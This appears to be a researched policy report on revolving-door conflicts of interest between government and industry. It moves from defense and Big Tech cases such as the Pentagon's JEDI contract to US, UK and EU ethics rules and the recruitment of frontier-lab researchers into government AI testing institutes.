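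Studies of defense cover the hiring companies more than the officials' decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has counted former Defense Department officials at large contractors. These counts show that many officials make this move, but not that it changed any contract. Luechinger and Moser (2014), whom Incerti cites, found that US defense companies' share prices rose when they hired people from the department.

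Other research on government purchasing comes closer to measuring the cost to the public. According to Charles-Cadogan's summary, Emery and Faccio found that firms were more likely to win federal contracts after appointing recent former regulators, and that renegotiation made some of those contracts more expensive. But Incerti cites a study of Brazilian medical suppliers in which firms that had hired former officials offered the government lower prices.

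### Officials who arrive from industry

Most of this research is about people leaving government, whereas much of the concern about AI testing is about people arriving from the labs. The evidence on arrivals is more limited and mixed. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in results.

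*When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that SEC reviewers from industry favored their former employers, although the effect faded over time. Loyalty to old colleagues, or a financial interest that eventually ended, would explain this better than a shared industry outlook.

Charles-Cadogan describes a European study by Colonnello and colleagues (2023) that found wider effects when former financial executives sat on the boards of bank supervisors. Their presence was associated with higher bank valuations, faster growth and lower regulatory capital, which banks must hold to absorb losses. Investors may have expected softer treatment or more competent supervision, but the lower capital is harder to explain by competence.

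### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they look at different stages of an official's work. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see every approval and rejection, deHaan and colleagues could see only what happened after the SEC had filed a case, and Lucca and colleagues couldn't link individual officials to decisions. Researchers are more likely to miss favors when they can see less of the early choices officials make out of public view.

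People who leave also differ from people who stay. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, officials who kept their salaries under the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues and were more likely to leave, so comparing leavers with stayers may partly measure differences in ability. The number who leave depends on the job too. *Foot Out the Door* found that, among senior and policy officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, only about 6.5 percent of those who left government became lobbyists.

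Whether the prospect of a private job makes officials lenient or tough probably depends mostly on how much freedom they have and who is watching. A patent examiner's supervisor must approve her decisions but often does so with little scrutiny. Each letter she sends carries her name and the law firm's, so the firm knows which examiner was lenient, and hardly anyone else will ever read it. An SEC trial lawyer faces opposing counsel in a public court, where a weak performance would embarrass her in front of firms she might want to join. Leniency would therefore plausibly help the examiner get hired, while toughness would help the trial lawyer.

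### Which of these jobs resemble AI testing

Drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the closest match. Specialists judge a company's product before its release, rely heavily on the company's own evidence, and have skills that the same companies hire for. The best-known study of these reviewers is only a count. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010, mainly through LinkedIn and other public records. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reported that 26 of them left the agency and that 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies.

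The 15 who went to industry were 27 percent of all the reviewers. The true share could be higher because, according to *The Hospitalist*, Bien and Prasad couldn't trace everyone who left. If the other 11 who left had all gone to industry too, the share would be 47 percent. Bien and Prasad said they were concerned but accepted that the move "seems logical" (quoted in Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). They didn't examine whether the 15 had been easier on the companies' drugs, and with so few people it would have been hard to tell.

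Like patent examiners, AI evaluators make technical judgments that outsiders find hard to check, and they could earn more elsewhere. However, an examiner might go on to work for any of hundreds of law firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Evaluators are therefore often testing the model of a likely future employer, which should make favoritism more tempting. But they also tend to work in teams, so one person may have less control over the result.

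The SEC results would apply best to AI evaluators if they could build their reputations by finding dangerous flaws. Someone who publicly breaks a model's safeguards demonstrates her skill to every lab. But CAISI no longer publishes its research, so the company that made the model may be the only potential employer that learns how tough a CAISI evaluator was.

Researchers may never be able to repeat the patent study for AI, because testing centers make too few decisions. Suppose ordinary evaluators approve 63 percent of models and those who later join the labs approve 71.5 percent, a gap the size of Tabakovic and Wollmann's lower estimate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, a researcher would need about 470 decisions from each group. A center that made 50 decisions a year, split evenly between the groups, would need almost 19 years to produce them. Anyone who suspects favoritism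 at a testing center will have to investigate individual cases, looking at who worked on an evaluation and how its conclusions changed between drafts.

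## Big Tech and government before frontier AI

Staff moved between technology companies and the US government long before frontier labs mattered to Washington. The best-documented moves are Google's under President Obama. In April 2016 a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability (2016), listed 258 moves by 251 people. Of these, 197, or about three-quarters, were from government to Google, according to The Next Web's *Report shows Google has given 197 former US government employees jobs* (2016). But for the White House and federal advisory boards, Tech Transparency Project's *Google's US Revolving Door*, which details the count, lists 31 people who joined from Google or its main outside firms and 22 who went the other way.

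The researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who had worked for both Google and the government. They included campaign staff, people who had held another job in between, and people from Google's law firms and from a company funded by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Fewer than 251 were therefore Google employees who joined the administration or officials who joined Google itself. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court at the time, later confirmed that it had helped to pay for the project. This may explain why the project began with Google, but it doesn't make the list wrong. The Conversation put the equivalent figure for Apple at 31, though it's unclear whether anyone had searched for Apple's people as thoroughly.

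A count of moves can't show whether Google benefited from them, but there is a little evidence that some former employees stayed in contact with the company after joining the government. The White House reprimanded Andrew McLaughlin, a deputy chief technology officer who had come from Google, for using a personal email account to discuss policy with his old employer. The Tech Transparency Project found that four former Google employees had met Google representatives at the White House within months of their appointments, meetings that may have broken Obama's ethics rules.

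### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law, so its officials could do technology companies more direct harm than most of the people on the Google list. *The FTC's Big Tech Revolving Door Problem*, Claypool's 2019 report for the consumer group Public Citizen, covers 41 people who had been commissioners or had run the competition or consumer protection bureaus over the previous two decades. Of these, 26 had worked on behalf of the technology sector before or after their time at the FTC, including all nine listed directors of the competition bureau.

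Some of these ties are much closer than others. Susan Creighton ran the FTC's competition bureau until 2005 and was later Google's lead outside lawyer when the agency investigated the company. Terrell McSweeny, a former commissioner, is on the list because she joined a law firm whose clients included Facebook and Uber, but Claypool doesn't claim that she worked for either.

Claypool suggests that such ties help explain why the FTC was slow to act against technology companies. But most experienced competition lawyers have represented large companies, so the FTC would probably have had many officials with such ties even if it had enforced the law aggressively. Joseph Simons, the chair when the report came out, is on the list because his clients had included Microsoft and Sony, yet the following year he voted to sue Facebook for illegal monopolization.

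Another commissioner's career shows how little recusal can cover. Google had funded at least four of Joshua Wright's academic papers before he joined the FTC in 2013, and he recused himself from Google cases for two years. He left in 2015. The FTC's inspector general found that an unnamed former official had met or tried to meet FTC staff at least six times in 2017 to push for a settlement with Qualcomm. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* identifies the official as Wright, who had worked on the case as a commissioner and was therefore banned for life from lobbying his former colleagues about it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Wright's recusal had applied to Google, not Qualcomm, and had ended when he left office.

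People with ties to Big Tech joined the Trump administration as well as Democratic ones. In a memo, Public Citizen identified more than 20 Trump appointees who had been affiliated with Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google or Microsoft, according to a release reposted by Veterans News Report.

Staff moved between Big Tech and government in Europe too. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's European Revolving Door* found at least 80 moves between Google and European governments over about a decade, 65 of them by officials going to Google. In 2015, for example, Google hired Georgios Mavros, an adviser to a French member of the European Parliament, as a lobbyist. In 2018, Facebook hired Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, to run its global affairs. Clegg had left office more than three years earlier, so he was past the two-year period in which former ministers had to seek advice about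 new jobs. A waiting period of that length reduces the value of an adviser's current contacts more than the value of a politician's name and experience.

### Eric Schmidt's advisory posts

*Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that the Pentagon had picked Schmidt to lead its new Defense Innovation Board, which would advise it on technology, while he was still executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He chaired the board for four years. From 2018 to 2021 he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security and defense. Both bodies were influential, although neither could award contracts.

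He held $5.3 billion in Alphabet shares after leaving its board, according to a New York Times article preserved in News Sniffer's *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’*. A 1 percent rise in the share price would have made him $53 million.

The Pentagon and Google tried to keep Eric Schmidt's roles with each of them separate. Schmidt told Defense One (*Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project*, 2018) that he wasn't allowed to hear about Google's defense business and had learned from the press that the company was working on a Pentagon AI project. He said the same rule kept him out of discussions of JEDI, an upcoming cloud computing contract that Google was preparing to bid for.

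However, Schmidt's board had already urged the Pentagon in October 2016 to fix its shortage of computing and storage, and Defense One interpreted the board's recommendations as a call for a single large cloud contract. The separation rule could keep Schmidt away from Google's bid, but it couldn't stop him from giving general advice that might lead to a contract Google could bid on. Google withdrew from the competition later in 2018.

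Schmidt's smaller investments may have been the more serious conflict. JEDI was worth at most $10 billion over ten years, so winning the whole contract would have added less than 1 percent to Alphabet's annual revenue, which was about $137 billion in 2018. A modest government contract, by contrast, can transform a start-up. According to a CNBC investigation reproduced by Newsio, Schmidt and organizations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times while he chaired the AI commission, and the details weren't public. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a particular recommendation would help a company he partly owned.

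Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's conflicts of interest in a letter to the defense secretary, who is legally responsible for the ethics of the department's advisory boards. The letter accompanies her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022). Schmidt responded to such criticism by saying that he had followed the rules, and there was no indication that he had broken any.

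His defenders could also point to the commission's final report. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Wire China for *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that, unlike most government reports, it wouldn't be ignored. The critics worried largely about who was behind the report, but Gerstell gave "who wrote it" as one reason it would have influence.

The case for capture is weak by the stricter definition, since many people in Washington wanted more spending on AI because of China and might have got it under any chair. There is a strong case for a conflict of interest, though, because advice to spend more on AI would tend to help anyone who owned a wide range of AI companies. Rules about particular contracts are poorly suited to that kind of interest.

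### The JEDI contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was meant to give the Pentagon a single supplier of cloud computing. The procurement is an unusually good test of recusal because one official broke the rules and investigators reconstructed his actions almost day by day. Most of the detail comes from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020).

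Deap Ubhi worked for Amazon's cloud business until January 2016, left to found a restaurant reservation company called Tablehero, and joined the Defense Digital Service, a small technology team at the Pentagon, that August. Ethics rules kept him off matters involving Amazon for a year after he left the company, but that year had ended months before his director put him on the cloud project in September 2017. The deputy director said that Ubhi's deep understanding of Amazon's cloud had been helpful in early discussions, so the experience that made his position delicate was also part of why the Pentagon wanted him.

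Nine days later he was talking to Amazon about a job.

| Date in 2017 | On the cloud project | With Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Joins the team | |
| September 22 | | Contacts his former boss about a job |
| October 3 | Drafts a statement of the problem to be solved | Promises to come back |
| October 18 | Attends the Pentagon's meeting with Amazon | |
| October 19–26 | Attends meetings with Microsoft, VMware and Google | Applies, and receives an offer |
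| October 27 | | Accepts the offer |
| October 31 | Withdraws from the project | |
| November 27 | | Starts work |

He withdrew 39 days after the job talks restarted and gave a false reason. He told Pentagon lawyers that Amazon was interested in buying Tablehero, but Amazon had declined to buy the company the previous December. He also told Amazon that Pentagon ethics officials had cleared his job talks, though he had never mentioned the talks to those officials.

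The Pentagon had given Ubhi several chances to disclose. Earlier in 2017 he had spent months discussing a different Amazon job, and during that time his team required every employee to review their finances with its lawyer. Ubhi asked beforehand whether attorney-client privilege would protect the conversation, and the lawyer replied that the privilege belonged to the government, not to him. He met the lawyer but did not mention the job.

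In July 2018 the contracting officer, who was responsible for the integrity of the purchase, concluded that he had recused himself promptly. She learned otherwise in February 2019, when Amazon wrote to tell her that it had never offered to buy Tablehero. Amazon had seen his recusal letter in the court papers after Oracle sued over the terms of the contract.

The inspector general found that Ubhi had lied three times and violated ethics rules but hadn't affected the contract. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Ubhi had already left, so the inspector general could recommend little more than recording his misconduct in his personnel file.

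The evidence that he made no difference is fairly good. A colleague rewrote his problem statement from scratch because it was too general to be useful. A steering group he didn't belong to had already leaned towards a single supplier, and officials were still arguing about it in April 2018, months after he had gone. The Pentagon then chose Microsoft over Amazon in October 2019. That choice is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amazon alleged that the White House had pressed the Pentagon to choose someone else. The people who chose the winner denied feeling any pressure, but a claim of presidential privilege prevented the inspector general from investigating fully.

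Oracle argued in court that a criminal conflict of interest should void the process whether or not it had changed anything. Judge Bryson (2020), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*, rejected this argument for the federal appeals court, holding that a conflict matters only if it materially affects the contract. He called some of the conduct "troubling". The court had to accept the contracting officer's finding of no effect if it was rational, rather than decide the question afresh. Oracle would have lost anyway because it couldn't meet one of the security requirements. In October 2021, the Supreme Court declined to hear Oracle's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States*.

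In a memo to Grassley (2021), a Republican senator, his staff called it odd that the inspector general had found misconduct by individuals but little wrong with the process, and said that whistleblowers had raised concerns about both the design of JEDI and the contracting. The inspector general had also found the Pentagon's legal basis for using a single supplier sound, although a lower court had already ruled that the exception the Pentagon relied on didn't fit the contract.

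Other officials on the project handled their conflicts differently:

- Victor Gavin, a Navy official, told his supervisor in writing that he was exploring a job at Amazon, and withdrew from Amazon matters. After accepting the job he went to a JEDI strategy meeting, having asked an ethics lawyer for permission without mentioning that he had accepted. He argued there for using several suppliers. The contracting officer thought he had broken the rules, and the inspector general thought he had only shown poor judgment.
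- Stacy Cummings, a senior purchasing official, had properly reported owning between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock. She then took part in discussions of how to proceed when Microsoft was one of the two bidders left, which was a violation.
- Mark Esper, the defense secretary, recused himself because his son worked at IBM, but only after five briefings on the project. IBM was already out of the running.

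Cummings's case is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who relies on disclosure forms, because she had told the government about the stock and nobody stopped her from attending.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and later divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

### From cloud contracts to AI testing

The people who know most about a company's technology have often worked there. This made Ubhi both useful and risky, and frontier AI has the same problem. But the main concern has shifted from people leaving government to people joining it. Most people in the Google counts were leaving government, and could offer the company their contacts and their knowledge of how agencies work. The new AI testing bodies needed to recruit people with technical knowledge, so they had to worry more about the stakes recruits still held in the labs and their obligations to them.

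The testing bodies' procedures were also much less settled at the start. The FTC had a century of law to draw on and dealt mostly with named companies in named cases, which makes it fairly clear when an official should step aside. An office that is still deciding how to test models is more like the cloud project in October 2017, which had no contract or solicitation yet. The inspector general concluded that the project hadn't yet become a specific matter under the purchasing rules, but acknowledged that how officials define a problem can strongly influence the solution. An evaluator who helps choose which dangers to measure could favor a lab in the same way, without working on that lab's model.

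Oracle, a losing bidder for the JEDI contract, had the money and the legal right to sue. Without its lawsuit, Ubhi's story about Tablehero might have gone unchallenged. A lab that thinks a testing center was too lenient with a competitor has no obvious way to bring a similar challenge, especially if the center doesn't publish its results.

The Pentagon also did not depend on Ubhi. It listed 72 people as having worked "personally and substantially" on JEDI in the year after he joined, and someone else was available to discard his draft and write a better one. By contrast, in a new testing office with only two or three specialists in a field such as biological weapons, the colleague checking a conflicted evaluator's work might have come from the same lab, and recusing both could leave nobody able to run the test.

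## Conflict-of-interest, recusal and cooling-off rules

A lab researcher who joins a US testing office could commit a crime by testing a model while she still owns shares in the company that built it. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach was willful. The interests of her spouse and minor children count as her own. So do those of any company she is negotiating with about a job, which is why Deap Ubhi's talks with Amazon were a problem while he was working on JEDI.

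The ban doesn't cover much of what officials do, because it applies only to a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) requires a particular matter to focus on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country doesn't. There are so few frontier labs that a testing standard written for them would almost certainly qualify, and an evaluation of one company's model would qualify even more clearly. General advice to spend more on AI, like that of Eric Schmidt's commission, might not.

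The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances, meaning a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. The size of the gain is irrelevant, so in principle a single share could disqualify her. In practice, the regulations exempt small holdings. The limits depend on the work and include whatever her spouse and minor children own:

| Work | Most the family can hold in affected companies |
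|---|---|
| Testing a company's model while holding its shares | $15,000 |
| Testing one company's model while holding shares in a rival | $25,000 |
| Writing rules for the whole industry | $25,000 in any one company, $50,000 in all |

The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the lowest limit on exempt shareholdings from $5,000 to $15,000, where it remains. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever the amount, and those in funds that specialize in one industry are exempt up to $50,000. The exemptions for company shares cover only publicly traded ones. An official can therefore test Google's models while holding $14,000 of stock in its parent company, but gets no exemption for even $100 of stock in an unlisted lab.

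Even after she sells the shares, a separate impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, normally keeps her out of cases involving her former employer, such as testing its models, for a year after she leaves it, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. One of the government's examples is an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency whose old employer, a waste company, owes him a pension of $500 a month. Checking whether the company obeys the rules won't affect his pension, so he has no financial conflict, but he still has to consider whether people would trust his judgment. The agency can let an employee take part anyway if its need for her outweighs the doubts, and a small testing office could make that argument about almost any specialist.

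Under 5 CFR 2635.503, an official who came from a lab faces a longer recusal, two years, from matters in which the lab is a party if it paid her more than $10,000 after learning that she might join the government and the payment wasn't part of an established program. Letting a departing researcher keep $500,000 of unvested shares as a favor would trigger this rule, but it probably wouldn't if the lab had a standing policy of doing so for everyone who left for public service.

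### Recusal, sale or waiver

An official with a financial conflict can recuse herself, sell the asset, or ask for a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the conflict. Recusal costs her no money, but outsiders can rarely check whether she has recused herself, because most employees don't have to record a recusal in writing.

Selling assets to resolve a conflict of interest can mean a large tax bill. If the government directs an official to sell, she can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which defers the tax on her gain provided she reinvests the proceeds in Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. She must get the certificate before she sells, so a recruit who sells before starting work to avoid a conflict gets no relief.

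To grant a waiver, the official responsible for appointing her must decide in advance that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. That official may badly want to hire her, although the public can request a copy of the waiver. Agencies issued 249 of these waivers in 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, by Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026) for the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, gives an average of 120 a year for 2021 to 2024. The increase could mean that agencies became more lenient, or that they hired more people with large investments. Part-time officials follow lighter rules, and staff on loan from another employer follow a different set.

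### A researcher with $3 million in lab shares

Suppose a researcher holds $3 million in vested shares of a private lab, which cost her almost nothing, and leaves the lab for a full-time job at CAISI. She can't test her old lab's models or help write standards for frontier labs. It is less obvious whether she can test a rival's model.

The closest official example involves a member of a drug advisory committee who owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar lung cancer drug on the market. That company would lose sales if the government approved the new drug. He can take part only because his stake is below the $25,000 exemption limit for stock in rivals. The researcher's stake is 120 times that limit, and because her lab is private, the exemption wouldn't cover a stake of any size.

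The comparison isn't perfect, because a drug can't go on sale without approval, whereas CAISI has no power to block a model. If a bad test result did delay a model, its customers could go to several other labs, so a lawyer could argue that any effect on her shares is too speculative to count. But CAISI's part in ending the export controls on Anthropic makes it harder to claim that its results have no commercial effect. If a rival's delay raised the value of her old lab by 0.5 percent, she would gain $15,000.

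A cautious ethics official would probably tell her to stay out of both, leaving CAISI with a model tester who could test few leading models. A waiver would also be hard to justify. One factor is the size of the stake relative to her total wealth, so a very rich recruit might qualify, but $3 million in one company would be a large share of most researchers' wealth.

So she probably has to sell. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, the tax on a $3 million gain would be $714,000, more than three years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale. A certificate would let her defer all of the tax, but she would still need a buyer. If her lab let employees sell only at occasional company-run sales, and the next one was eight months away, she might be unable to do much of her job until then. After selling, she could test any rival's model, and a year after leaving the lab she could normally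 test its models too.

A stock-market listing would make this easier. Anthropic listed in mid-November 2026, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). A listing gives shareholders a market price and plenty of buyers, though insiders often have to agree not to sell for about six months afterwards. It also makes the exemptions available, so she could keep $25,000 of her shares while testing a rival's model, or $15,000 while testing her old lab's. Either amount is less than 1 percent of her stake, so she would still have to sell nearly everything. If she kept exactly $15,000 and the price then rose, she would have to sell a little more or step aside.

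A listing also creates conflicts for colleagues who have never worked at a lab, because they and their spouses can now buy its shares.

### After leaving government

US law limits whom former officials may contact much more than where they may work. *18 USC 207* permanently bars former officials from contacting any federal agency or court to influence it on someone else's behalf about a specific case or contract they worked on. For two years, it also bars the same contacts about specific matters that were pending under their authority in their last year in government, even if they never worked on them. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they can't ask their old agency for official action on any subject on someone else's behalf. For cabinet secretaries and a few others, this period lasts two years.

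The permanent ban may have little effect in AI testing, because it lasts only as long as the matter it covers, and labs replace their models every few months. An evaluator who tested a lab's spring model and joined the lab in the summer might be free to discuss its autumn model with her former government colleagues, if government lawyers treated the new model as a new matter. A cooling-off period would prevent this only if she had been a senior employee.

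A few rules restrict former officials' pay or work as well as their contacts. The procurement pay ban stops officials who awarded or managed a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), some former high-level officials also cannot do certain advisory work for foreign governments for a year.

Senior defense officials face extra limits under section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act. Those who ranked with three- and four-star generals can't lobby the Defense Department for two years after leaving, or for one year if they ranked with one- and two-star generals. Lobbying here includes research and planning to support someone else's contacts with officials.

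Except where rules like these apply, former officials can legally give advice behind the scenes. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) acknowledges that section 207 doesn't address such help, or a former employee's knowledge of nonpublic information. In the same notice, the FTC abolished its stricter rule, which had required former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. It argued that lawyers' professional rules already generally prevent them from helping behind the scenes on matters they handled in government. Those rules don't usually cover machine-learning researchers or generals, because most of them aren't lawyers.

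The FTC also said its stricter rule had deterred economists and technologists, who faced no similar limits at other agencies. This is plausible, although the simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggested that tightening a different restriction would barely affect recruitment.

### A defense official who joins a lab after two months

Suppose a civilian official equal in rank to a four-star general leaves the Pentagon on September 1, 2026, and joins a lab on November 1. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same gap for Dan Driscoll. While in office, the official helped shape a $200 million contract with the lab. An office under her was working on another, worth $50 million, but she had no part in it. The lab now hopes to win a third, which the Pentagon hasn't started to plan.

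| What she might do for the lab | When she may do it |
|---|---|
| Contact any federal agency about the $200 million contract | Never |
| Contact any federal agency about the $50 million contract | From September 1, 2028 |
| Ask a colonel at the Pentagon to consider the lab for the new contract | From September 1, 2027 |
| Lobby a general or political appointee there for the new contract | From September 1, 2028 |
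| Lobby Congress, or another department about its own new projects | From her first day |
| Explain to the lab's staff how the Pentagon buys software | From her first day |

The lab can therefore immediately use much of what she knows. She is allowed to tell a colleague how the Pentagon's budget works, but not to prepare him for a lobbying meeting with a general. This boundary is hard to police because both conversations could happen in the same room on the same afternoon.

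None of these rules prevents her from taking the job. The procurement pay ban would do so if she had personally decided to award the $200 million contract. If she had made that decision on March 1, 2026, she couldn't accept pay from the lab until March 1, 2027. On a salary of $1.2 million, the extra four months would cost her $400,000. But officials at her level usually leave such decisions to procurement staff, so the toughest rule mostly affects people with less influence over policy.

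If she began negotiating with the lab on July 1, she also had to stay out of matters affecting the lab's finances for her last two months in government and notify her ethics office in writing. Senior officials across the government filed 3,568 such notices in 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics.

### No presidential ethics pledge

Recent presidents had filled some of these gaps by requiring their appointees to sign an ethics pledge. Trump rescinded Biden's pledge on the first day of his second term and had not replaced it by late July 2026, according to *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026). Shaw found several former officials lobbying their old offices within months of leaving. The one-year cooling-off period in section 207 still applies to officials senior enough to meet its threshold.

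The ethics pledges from Biden's term and Trump's first term both required appointees to stay out of their former employers' cases for two years, as Senator Warren noted in a letter about the transition. Trump's pledge also banned them from lobbying their old agencies for five years. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said in The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* that nobody had enforced it, and Trump released everyone from it on the last day of that term.

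Biden's pledge did the most to close the gaps that matter for AI. It restricted "shadow lobbying" by former senior appointees, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees*, so the defense official would have had to be more careful about helping colleagues behind the scenes. It also banned appointees from accepting payments that an employer reserves for people entering government, according to a U.S. Department of the Interior summary. That ban would have applied to appointees from the lab with a standing policy of letting such people keep their unvested shares.

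However, the pledges bound only political appointees. They could have covered a director of CAISI, but not a researcher who took an ordinary civil service job there.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies on advice and conditions rather than criminal law. Until October 2025, former ministers and the most senior civil servants had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could recommend a waiting period or limits on a new job but couldn't punish anyone who ignored it. When the government closed the committee, the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving former ministers, the Civil Service Commission took over those involving the most senior officials, and departments continued to handle everyone else. The government said it would expect ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay.

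A researcher leaving UK AISI for a lab would therefore normally deal with her own department, which could attach conditions to the move. The conditions can restrict advice as well as lobbying, for example by barring her from working on her new employer's bids for government contracts, so in principle they can cover work that section 207 doesn't.

The EU Staff Regulations, which apply to the AI Office, are stricter on paper about both staff who join and staff who leave. An official can't keep a stake in a company under her institution's authority if it is large enough to threaten her independence. The regulations set no fixed limit, but a $3 million stake in a frontier lab would be very hard to defend.

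For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their old institution about any new job. The institution can forbid the job if it relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with the institution's interests. The Commission could therefore stop an AI Office inspector from joining a lab she had inspected, whereas a US official in the same position could usually start the next day. If the Commission doesn't reply to the notice within 30 working days, the official can take the job. Senior officials also normally can't lobby their former colleagues for a year on matters they handled.

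### Enforcement

US prosecutors rarely use section 208, "Acts affecting a personal financial interest." As of August, TRAC, a research center that tracks federal prosecutions, listed two section 208 prosecutions for fiscal year 2026. Agencies suspect many more violations than that, so the small number of cases does not necessarily mean that most officials obey the law. In 2025, agencies referred 141 potential violations of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute 94 percent of them.

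Dylus-Yukins and Payne see this as a sign that the department is losing interest in such cases, and point out that agencies made an average of only 56 referrals a year under Biden. But almost all of the increase came from the Treasury, which made 81 of the 2025 referrals. Other agencies made 60, close to the old average. Dylus-Yukins and Payne also don't give the share of cases that prosecutors declined in earlier years, so it's hard to tell whether prosecutors have become more lenient. Other evidence does suggest that enforcement has weakened. Weissman (2026), a critic of the administration, told the Senate that the administration had gutted the Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corruption by officials.

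Agencies can also discipline their own staff. They reported 1,098 disciplinary actions for breaches of the general ethics standards in 2025, but only 18 for breaking the ethics statutes, two-thirds of them under section 208.

Officials filed 99 percent of the public financial disclosure reports due in 2025, but the 418 missing reports were almost four times as many as in 2024. Agencies didn't refer anyone to the attorney general for failing to file.

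The government also had fewer people to catch problems. It lost 274 full-time ethics officials in 2025, and the number at the White House fell from 18 to 4. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, may have unusually many cases to watch. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* found apparent conflicts among more than a quarter of the department's senior Trump appointees, though an apparent conflict isn't a violation.

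The Office of Government Ethics oversees agencies' ethics programs but can't prosecute anyone. It has had a series of temporary leaders who also held other jobs in the administration, according to CREW's *Trump’s unprecedented meddling has turned OGE into a revolving door*. In June 2026, Trump picked Michael Chamberlain to run the office. Chamberlain had founded a conservative watchdog group that often raised concerns about Biden's appointees, according to Bogardus's *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (2026).

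### Proposals for reform

Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* calls on Congress to create an independent body to investigate violations and enforce the ethics laws. This would address the weakest part of the current system, and an outside investigator might be more willing than a small testing office to question that office's only biosecurity specialist. The group also wants limits on lobbyists who join the government to oversee industries they used to represent, but these wouldn't affect most lab researchers because they have never been lobbyists.

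Warren proposed that appointees stay out of their former employers' cases for four years instead of two. Under that rule, an official at a large department might miss an occasional meeting, but a specialist at a testing center that deals with only a handful of labs might leave before being allowed to test a former employer's models.

During his 2024 campaign, Trump promised to ban former federal employees from taking jobs at companies they had regulated. In February 2026, PolitiFact rated the promise "Stalled". Such a ban would close the behind-the-scenes gap more completely than any limit on contacts, but it would also strongly discourage researchers who wanted to return to a lab from ever working for CAISI. None of these proposals would help a recruit sell shares in a private lab, though having to wait to sell could keep her from testing models for months.

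## Recruiting lab researchers into government AI institutes

Governments put up with these complications because their civil services employ hardly anyone who has trained a large AI model, tested one for dangerous abilities or broken through its safeguards. The AI Security Institute tells job applicants that Britain founded it because acting responsibly on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". A government that relied on consultants or the labs instead would have nobody of its own to check their answers.

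### What only practice teaches

A newcomer can learn a lot about AI testing by reading. Labs and academics publish training methods, test questions and descriptions of attacks that got past a model's safeguards, and UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. But some knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, comes mostly from doing the work, and people struggle to put it into words even when they want to share it.

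Much of the tacit knowledge in AI testing is about interpreting failure. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of time or struggled with the tools the tester gave it. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of a set of tasks with well-chosen tools and instructions, but only 20 percent with the default ones. If the government's threshold for concern is 50 percent, a beginner who runs the default test will wrongly report that the model falls below it.

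Experience also helps with checking a lab's claims. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertises a job that could include reviewing labs' risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Someone who has written one under deadline will have a fair idea of where they tend to be weak. The same job involves examining a model's internal activity for signs of misbehavior that its answers don't reveal. The methods are published, but judging whether a signal is real takes practice.

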